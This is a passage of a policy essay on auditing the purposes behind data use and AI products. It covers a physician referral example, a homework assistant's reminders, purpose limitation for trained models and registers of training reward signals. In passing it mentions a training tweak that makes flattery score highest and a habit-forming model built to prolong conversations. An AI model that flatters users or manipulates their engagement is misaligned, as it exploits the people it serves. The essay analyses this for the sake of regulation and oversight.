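The main example is a physician who takes an X-ray at a hospital and may send it for analysis to a private practice that he owns. Nine times out of ten, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis, which scores 12. If he sends it anyway, he delays the diagnosis by a step, and a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the plan's value from 10.8 to 9.72. Sending the X-ray is therefore not the best plan for treatment, and an auditor who finds this in the records can conclude that he broke a rule that allows referrals only for treatment.

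In the tenth case, the X-ray is unclear and sending it is the best way to reach a diagnosis. But a physician who cared only about his fee would send it too. The auditor can't show that the physician in this case did anything wrong, or that his motive was good. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that proving compliance with such a rule is practically impossible, because some other purpose would nearly always explain the same behaviour.

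The same problem arises with a homework assistant that can send a pupil a reminder at six o'clock. Suppose its maker could be aiming for either learning or daily visits. A visit is worth 10 points of learning if the pupil still has algebra to practise, and nothing if she has finished and understood it.

| Pupil's situation | Chance of a visit without / with a reminder | Expected learning without / with | Best plan for learning | Best plan for visits |
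|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra still to do | 30% / 60% | 3 / 6 | Send | Send |
| Algebra finished | 10% / 40% | 0 / 0 | Don't send | Send |

Suppose the log shows that the assistant sent a reminder at 6:00 and the pupil opened the app at 6:04. If she still had algebra to do, either purpose would have justified the reminder, and even a perfect log of that evening couldn't show which one it served. If she had finished, the reminder was redundant for learning, so a maker planning only for learning would not have sent it. But a log that records only reminders and visits doesn't show whether she had finished.

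An auditor would learn more from the evenings when the two purposes conflict. If the company's records showed that 4,000 of 10,000 reminders went to pupils with nothing left to practise, the aim of helping pupils learn could not explain those 4,000. The auditor would also want to know how the team chose the reminders' timing, and whether it tested the reminders' effect on learning or only on visits.

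One weakness of the definition is that it assumes people plan well. A maker that sincerely believed extra visits always help pupils learn would send useless reminders for the sake of learning, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had another purpose. Companies also usually have several purposes at once. Tschantz and colleagues admit that their definition runs into difficulty when one plan serves several purposes, and a product team that wants pupils both to learn and to return may not have a single purpose.

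A purpose check such as Policy Zones isn't designed to do any of this. If the maker labels the reminder software "learning support", and the pupils' records may be used for learning support, the check will let the software run on both kinds of evening.

### Training objectives and purpose limits for models

None of these controls covers a model's training objective, which defines what training rewards. In the earlier novel example, raising the weight on user approval from 0.20 to 0.45 was enough to make flattery score highest. A company could make that change without altering the data, the labels or the permitted purpose.

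Encryption and local processing don't prevent purpose drift either. If a company installed a habit-forming model on a sealed server or a phone, the users' conversations would stay private while the model worked to prolong them.

Some researchers therefore want to extend purpose limitation, the legal rule that restricts the reuse of personal data, to models. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose that developers should be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trained a model on someone else's dataset would have to find out what it was collected for, even if the data was anonymous.

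In one hypothetical case, a hospital trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from voice recordings that patients volunteered to improve psychiatric care. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which uses it on people who phone the company. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict the sale. The GDPR does apply when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but an applicant who refuses consent may not get insurance. The model can harm people who were never patients at the hospital, and the patients' rights over their own data don't protect those people.

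Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't close this gap because it regulates risky uses of a system and not the transfer of a model from one use to another. They wrote before the final text was public, but their objection that the provider itself states the intended purpose applies to the Act as adopted. They would require developers to assess, before training a model, how others might misuse it. If the assessment found high-risk uses, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. A supervisory authority could bar the developer from publishing such a model openly and require it to offer access through its own servers instead, where the developer could turn away unsuitable users.

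The proposal would work well for the hospital's model, which has a narrow purpose and an obviously different second use, but it might also block good uses. For example, a crisis line might want to use the same model to decide whose call to answer first. The hospital's patients might be glad to help, but somebody would have to decide whether this use counted as psychiatric care. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open whether a new purpose must be the same as the original or only compatible with it, though they think the GDPR's test of compatibility is too vague.

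Purpose checks are harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a registered purpose as broad as ChatGPT's would rule out almost nothing. Roemmich (2025) describes a paradox in which laws that assume stable contexts and limited purposes have to govern systems whose function is to go beyond those contexts and purposes.

A register could reflect the training objective more closely if developers also had to list the reward signals used in training and the measures used to choose which version to release. A regulator would learn more from an entry stating that a company had begun to select models by return visits than from a new statement of purpose. Companies would object that this reveals trade secrets, and a list of signals without their weights would not show a change like the one from 0.20 to 0.45. An inspector with confidential access to the signals' weights could check for such changes.
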